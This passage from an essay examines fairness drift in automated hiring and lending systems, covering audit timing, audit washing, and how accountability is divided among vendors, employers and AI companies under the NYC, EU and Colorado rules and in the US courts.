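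Enforcement may well increase. The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, and a bigger budget. In May, Levine reported an authorised staff of 561, the most in the agency's history (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He also listed many enforcement actions, including some against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer, but did not mention Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described algorithmic decision-making as one of the commissioner's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

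The City Council has mostly added bodies instead of amending Local Law 144. In November 2025 it voted 48–0 for an office to assess the algorithms that city agencies use. CDO Magazine (2025) reports that this office will audit and monitor systems before and after deployment, which is more than the law requires of private employers. A separate bill, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (New York City Council, 2026), would create an AI oversight office inside the department to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. Council Member Julie Won introduced it in May 2026, and it went to committee.

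### When to audit again

Under Local Law 144, an audit expires after a year. This deadline is easy to check, and nobody has to judge whether anything important has changed. But an annual average can hide a change made partway through the year. Suppose an employer invites 50% of both groups for eight months, and then an update cuts Group B's rate to 35%. If the number of applicants is steady, Group B's rate for the year is 45% and the published impact ratio is 0.9, even though the ratio since the update is 0.7.

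The law requires yearly audits, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they would have added no new evidence. Employers or auditors also often posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a changed ratio meant the tool had changed. As a result, the law mostly hasn't produced a useful record of fairness over time.

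Another rule is to audit a system after it changes. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count, including those that come from continued learning. The rule directs audits to updates, an obvious source of trouble, but it gives the provider an incentive to describe every change as minor or planned. It also doesn't cover a system that becomes unfair while its code stays the same.

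The trigger for such an audit has to be a change in the population or the market. Cook County's northern suburbs needed new valuations because house prices had moved, which is why Liu wants audits to follow the market. An organisation can set such a trigger before launch. The lending rule discussed earlier could tolerate a fall of about 17 points in one group's repayment rate, so the lender might schedule an audit when it forecasts a fall of 10. But someone has to be monitoring the population already, or the organisation won't know when to call the auditor.

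I would expect no single trigger to be enough.

A fixed date for the next audit works best as a deadline, with an earlier audit if the vendor updates the model, the employer uses it for a new purpose, or the applicant pool changes by more than an agreed amount.

### Manipulation, independence and "audit washing"

An audit can be accurate and still mislead if the organisation chooses what goes into it. Researchers call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is about 0.8, so any one dataset has an even chance of showing a ratio above the threshold. An employer that can choose among five independent datasets has a 97% chance of finding at least one above it. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which audit providers worried that the law's vagueness could allow such cherry-picking.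 The remedy is to set the metric, the groups and the period before anyone sees the results.

Outside auditors who can only submit test cases face a different risk, that a vendor will recognise the cases and treat them specially. Auditors can make this harder by sending the cases through the same channel as real applications and comparing the answers with the employer's logs. They should also report what access they had, since Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that this can affect the outcome.

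Auditor independence is harder to secure. Under Local Law 144, the company under audit can choose and pay its auditor, much as Meta proposed and paid its reviewer. The market is small, and three firms produced more than half of the 44 reports. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' demographic group was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of it failing a tool. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because an employer might have dropped a tool that failed and published nothing.

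Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look fairer than the evidence warrants. Some audits in New York are plain examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and coloured every result green.

The best reply is that publication made these problems visible. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the audits only because the law had forced companies to post them, and about half the audits contained at least one unfavourable result. Without the law, many employers would probably never have calculated an impact ratio. This is a good reason to publish results, but it does little to justify letting companies summarise them as a pass. The argument also depends on outsiders having hundreds of hours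 to spare.

Some fixes are fairly inexpensive. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all on one page in a machine-readable format and keep old versions. The regulator could also assign the auditor and charge the employer. Employers could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

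### What a sound audit needs

Before launch, an auditor needs a written justification for the target and an independent measure to compare it with, such as illness in the healthcare case. The test records should resemble the people the system will assess. The report should name the system version and population it covers and give, for every group, the number of people and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Someone also needs the power to refuse the launch.

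After launch, the auditor needs complete logs that include what recruiters did with the scores, and an honest account of missing data. Results should stay on record so that next year's auditor can compare them. An alert should go to a named person with a deadline for responding. Local Law 144 has no such requirement for alerts.

Some tests are worth running both before and after launch, such as changing the name on a CV and scoring it again. The check on the target is also worth repeating once the employer has its own records of how its hires performed.

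A fixed set of stored applications may be the most useful tool. The auditor runs the model on the set before launch and again every month. If the results change by more than the normal variation between runs, someone has altered the model, perhaps a vendor that didn't announce an update. If the results stay the same while the impact ratio among real applicants falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the cause is more likely a change in who is applying or in how recruiters use the scores.

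## Who is accountable for unfairness, and when

Monthly tests on stored applications can help show why a hiring model's results have become less fair, but they don't show who should be held accountable.

Suppose a vendor builds a CV-screening tool on a language model that it rents from an AI company, and sells the tool to an employer in January 2028. In pre-launch tests, which an outside auditor confirms, Group B's impact ratio is 0.95. Two years later the employer interviews 40% of applicants from Group A and 28% from Group B, so the ratio has fallen to 0.7. For every 1,000 people who apply from Group B, 120 fewer get an interview than would at Group A's rate.

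On a design-centred view, the vendor is responsible for the work it did before the sale. It is to blame for later unfairness if it chose a poor target for the system to predict or tested carelessly, but not if its work was sound. Similarly, a carmaker isn't usually liable for brakes that were fine when the car left the factory. The vendor then knows in advance what it must do, and doesn't have to answer for applicants and recruiters it can't control.

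A monitoring view adds a duty that lasts as long as the tool is in use, and places it on whoever can observe the unfairness and stop it. These may be different organisations, depending on the cause:

| What changed | Who could notice first | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company replaced its language model | The vendor, if it retests | The vendor |
| The vendor changed the scoring | The vendor | The vendor |
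| Different people began to apply | The employer | The vendor by retraining, or the employer by pausing the tool |
| The employer raised the cut-off | The employer | The employer |
| Recruiters began overriding good scores in Group B | The employer | The employer |

Each of the four organisations has a defence that could be true. The AI company can say it never sold a hiring tool. The vendor can say its product passed its tests and the employer chose the cut-off. The employer can say it bought an audited product and can't see inside it. The auditor can say it described only one version of the product on one date. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it.

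The employer's defence is probably the weakest, because an employer can stop using a tool it can't repair. But the vendor may be better able to detect a bad update. An employer with ten Group B applicants a week might need 38 weeks to detect a moderate gap, while a vendor that pooled totals from 200 such employers could do it within a week.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI systems used in hiring, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Under the Act, the vendor in the example is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

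| Article | Who | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Before sale | Examine the data for likely biases and act on them |
| 15 | Provider | Before sale | Limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
| 26 | Deployer | During use | Monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend it if it presents a risk |
| 43(4) | Provider | After a substantial modification | Repeat the conformity assessment |
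| 72 | Provider | For the system's lifetime | Collect and analyse data on how it performs |

Article 10 is the closest to removing bias during design. It covers biases in training, validation and test data that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will become its future inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15's requirements are less clear for a vendor that retrains its tool by hand once a year on customers' past decisions.

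Articles 26 and 72 add continuing duties. The employer must put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the tool as the vendor's instructions describe. If it has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the regulator, and suspend use. This makes the organisation closest to the applicants responsible for stopping the tool, and failing to do so can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

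But the employer's duty depends heavily on those instructions. If they don't mention selection rates by group, an employer could follow them carefully without ever calculating those rates. Article 72 doesn't specify a fairness metric either. It requires monitoring of whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and the main requirement on bias concerns the provider's datasets. Those datasets may still appear adequate even as the impact ratio among real applicants falls.

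Article 26 also lets deployers delete a system's logs after six months unless another law requires them to be kept longer. A small employer that needs 38 weeks of data could lose its earliest logs before it had enough evidence. Colorado's new law requires records to be kept for three years, which is much more useful for finding slow changes.

Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private employers don't have to do this assessment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for carrying it out.

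An employer can itself become the provider, for example by putting its own name on a tool or substantially modifying it. Under 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the original provider must then hand over technical documents, disclose known ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception could let an AI company easily avoid helping the people who build hiring tools on its products.

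### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators' reason was that the technical standards and national bodies that providers need to comply were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

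The European Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council of member states preferred fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates at least mean that slow drafting of the standards cannot postpone the duties again without a new law.

The delay could exempt some systems for longer than 16 months, because the Act exempts older systems. If the vendor sells its tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the design changes significantly after 2 December. According to Cuatrecasas, the vendor can keep selling copies of the same model on these terms. If the tool becomes unfair in 2029 because different people apply, both the tool and the employer using it could still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in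 any case.

This rule is design-centred because it treats an unchanged product as an unchanged risk. It also gives vendors a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer. European equality law still protects rejected applicants against unjustified indirect discrimination, however old the software is, but they would have to discover the problem without help from the Act's monitoring duties.

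The other important change is Article 4a, which lets organisations process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The new article extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other systems because, according to the regulation's preamble, a deployer's actions can also cause bias. This removes a serious legal obstacle for an employer that wants to know whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority.

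The processing must be "strictly necessary", a stricter test than the Commission's original "necessary". The organisation has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do. It must restrict access, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. (Sex and age aren't among the EU's special categories of data, so monitoring by either doesn't need this permission, though ordinary privacy rules apply.)

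These conditions suit a single investigation better than ongoing monitoring. An organisation that deletes the data after each correction may be unable to recalculate old figures when its methods improve. It also can't pass the data to anyone else, so an employer apparently couldn't send applicants' ethnicity to the vendor that runs its monitoring. They could probably exchange group totals instead, if the groups were large enough that nobody could identify an individual.

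Article 4a also creates no duty to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses. This matters most for deployers, because Article 10's duty to examine data falls on providers.

### The draft standard on bias

Article 10 doesn't say which fairness metric to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard, prEN 18283, to help with this. The Commission requested it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The German standards institute, DIN, sells a draft dated November 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the standard's scope as bias from data and from design choices such as the algorithm.

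The draft gives more detail than the Act on what to decide before launch. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), a provider would have to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, then choose and justify a metric for each risk. It would also have to set its tolerances before testing and record everything in a "bias profile". This would make it harder to choose a metric just because the system passes it.

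The provider would also have to show that its system is acceptable, rather than leaving others to prove that it isn't. Suppose a vendor tests its system on 30 people from each of two groups, and the system selects half of each. An ordinary statistical test finds no evidence of bias, but with so few people the true gap could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. If the largest acceptable gap is 10 points, the vendor hasn't shown that its system is within the limit and needs more data.

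The draft requires testing of data and outputs but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. From a monitoring point of view, this is a serious weakness, because the required tests would miss any unfairness that recruiters introduce by overriding the tool.

Napolitano also objects that only providers and authorities see the bias profile, and that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Outsiders may therefore have to find discrimination on their own, as the campaign group Global Witness did with job adverts on Facebook. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that Facebook delivered such adverts in a discriminatory way. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling and argued that its system aims to reach the people most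 interested in an advert.

The 2026 amendments may help a little by letting public bodies that enforce equality law request documents from the provider or deployer through the market regulator. Those documents should include bias profiles, although a rejected applicant still couldn't read one.

Some critics doubt that standards bodies should decide such questions at all. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act hands difficult value judgements to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. A vague standard would give providers little guidance, while a detailed one might not fit the many uses of AI. But Davis and Schmidt accept that standards bodies can respond to technical change faster than legislators, and that providers gain legal certainty because those who follow an approved standard are presumed to comply with the Act.

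The rush to finish the standards adds to the concern about legitimacy. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that let late standards skip the final formal vote if public consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation are then deferred to the next edition. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts include work on bias, and that critics think the shortcuts weaken consensus. In November the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

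### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act combined duties before and after launch. Developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme, review each high-risk system for discrimination every year, and assess its impact every year and within 90 days of a major modification. Under these rules, the employer in the hiring example should have checked for the problem at least twice by 2030.

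None of this took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, weeks before the start date. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, to technology that has more than a trivial influence on decisions about jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and some other services. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* sets out the main duties. A developer must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and notify them of important updates. A deployer must tell people that it uses the system and, after an adverse decision, explain the system's role. People can then correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask for human review.

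The new law gives individuals useful rights, but those rights are poorly suited to finding unfairness between groups. Suppose 1,000 people from Group B apply and the employer rejects 720. If 5% of those rejected ask for a review and the reviewer reverses a quarter of the decisions, nine more people get interviews, and the group's interview rate rises from 28% to 28.9%. Even if every explanation were accurate, no applicant would learn that the group's rate used to be 38%.

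Supporters of the change argued that the 2024 act regulated too much. According to the law firm Goodwin, growing concern about this led to a bipartisan committee, whose recommendations the new law follows. The new law gives companies more freedom in how they test, and it covers banks and some healthcare organisations that the old act exempted.

The old act also came under legal pressure in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that parts of it violated free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the repeal may make some or all of those claims moot.

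EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the duty to report to the attorney general. It adds that the law exempts many organisations likely to use such systems, and that individuals can't sue under it because only the attorney general can enforce it. Companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

Goodwin replies that liability may encourage companies to do the testing anyway. If someone wins a discrimination claim under existing law, SB 26-189 divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault. A developer can be liable when the deployer used the system as intended, and a deployer is responsible for its own decisions and for unintended uses. A company that had tested its system could more easily show that it wasn't at fault.

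Lawyers disagree about how far this division limits what each party may have to pay. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full amount from any one responsible party. If a court awards $1 million and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%, but the vendor is bankrupt, the employer would have to pay the full $1 million. If liability is proportional, the employer would owe only its share, and the claimant would get $300,000. The law firm Goodwin reads the new law as ruling out joint and several liability, while Morrison Foerster, another firm, says only that the law doesn't extend it beyond what existing law provides.

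The law also limits indemnity clauses, which are contract terms that make one company pay for another's liability. Morrison Foerster reads the law as voiding any clause that would protect a company from the consequences of its own discriminatory conduct. This is a good rule because a large vendor could otherwise require every small customer to agree in advance to cover the vendor's liability.

But Goodwin's argument works only if companies expect claims. A rejected applicant who can't see group figures will rarely know they have a claim, and a company's own monitoring records could become evidence against it. Some companies may decide it is safer not to measure. A duty to measure removes that choice, which is the best argument for what Colorado repealed.

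### Vendors in court

American courts have already allowed discrimination claims against vendors to proceed under much older laws. One such case, *Louis v. SafeRent*, began in Massachusetts in 2022. A property manager had rejected Mary Louis, a black woman with a housing voucher, after the tenant-screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. The manager told her it couldn't override the result and didn't accept appeals.

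The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's score disadvantaged black and Hispanic renters because it relied on credit history and ignored the rent that a voucher guarantees. SafeRent answered that landlords, not SafeRent, make housing decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims continue. SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the terms in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent organisation validates the score.

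In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers control their own hiring.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly claimed that they delegated rejecting some applicants and advancing others to its software. Without such liability, an employer could hand its decisions to a vendor that discrimination law didn't cover. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age-discrimination claim. Workday had said its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the period.

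Neither ruling found that a vendor had discriminated, and trial court decisions don't bind other courts. But the reasoning in *Mobley* fits the monitoring view well. If a vendor acts as an employer's agent whenever its tool rejects someone, its responsibility continues long after the sale. Disparate-impact claims are also about the effects of a practice, so a vendor can't defend itself just by showing that the tool was fair at launch.

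### Federal policy on unequal effects

The federal government supported the plaintiffs' legal theories in both cases before it changed its policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review existing rules that impose it. The EEOC then decided that by the end of September it would close its remaining worker complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds, six months before its opinion against the federal hiring guidelines.

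The administration's main argument, also made in that opinion, is that such liability pushes organisations to make decisions by race. A further order in December 2025 suggested that Colorado's first law might force AI models to produce false results. Supporters of disparate-impact liability reply that people can't usually prove intent, especially when a model made the recommendation. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates also fear federal policy will hinder state rules on discriminatory AI.

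The dispute matters especially for fairness drift, which is usually unintended. If courts punished only deliberate discrimination, most people harmed by a drifting model would have no remedy. Disparate-impact claims remain available, and the Supreme Court has recognised them in employment, age and housing cases. But a private plaintiff, unlike a federal agency, has no investigators who can demand a company's records before suing.

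### Who monitors in practice

The best numbers come from American hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

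More than half of the hospitals using these models didn't report a local check for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins were more likely to evaluate them. This is worrying because a poor independent hospital that buys its model may have patients unlike those in the developer's data, and so may have the greatest need to check.

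The survey probably makes monitoring look more common than it is. Hospitals described their own behaviour, and a single check before launch could count as an evaluation. A federal report on the following year's survey found that about three-quarters checked for bias. That is encouraging, though the two surveys may not be directly comparable. Neither figure shows how many hospitals acted on what they found.

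British financial firms show how dependence on vendors can weaken oversight. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Although 84% had named someone accountable for their approach to AI, only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. Firms often attributed the gaps in their understanding to using models from other companies. The survey wasn't specifically about fairness, but an accountable person who doesn't understand a model will struggle to investigate a fairness alert.

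Interviews with developers suggest that many learn about unfairness from other people. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Most of the interviewees' teams had no fairness metrics to monitor, and some discovered serious problems through customer complaints or bad publicity. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams had trouble choosing metrics and getting demographic data, and business pressure led them to put paying customers ahead of marginalised groups.

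Both interview studies relied on volunteers and predate today's widespread use of language models. They can't show how many companies monitor, but they explain why a vendor that wants to monitor may not manage it. The vendor has little contact with rejected applicants, who aren't its customers, and the employer that hears their complaints may never pass them on.

### Putting the duty in a contract

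Because these laws leave so much undecided, the vendor and employer need to divide the work themselves. The employer should normally calculate selection rates, because it knows who applied and what its recruiters did. It should then send the vendor totals for each group. The vendor should compare totals across customers, announce each update before installing it, and keep the previous version available so the employer can return to it. The vendor needs similar commitments about updates from the AI company whose language model it rents. The amended AI Act already requires a written agreement on information and technical access between a high-risk provider and its suppliers, with an exception for some open-source components.

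The contract also has to specify what happens when the cause is unknown. In the hiring example, the vendor might suspect the recruiters while the employer suspects an update, and applicants would keep losing interviews while the two argued. A sensible term would require the employer to stop automatic rejections once the impact ratio stays below an agreed value, and to have recruiters read the applications the system would have rejected until someone finds the cause. The companies could decide later who pays for the recruiters' time.
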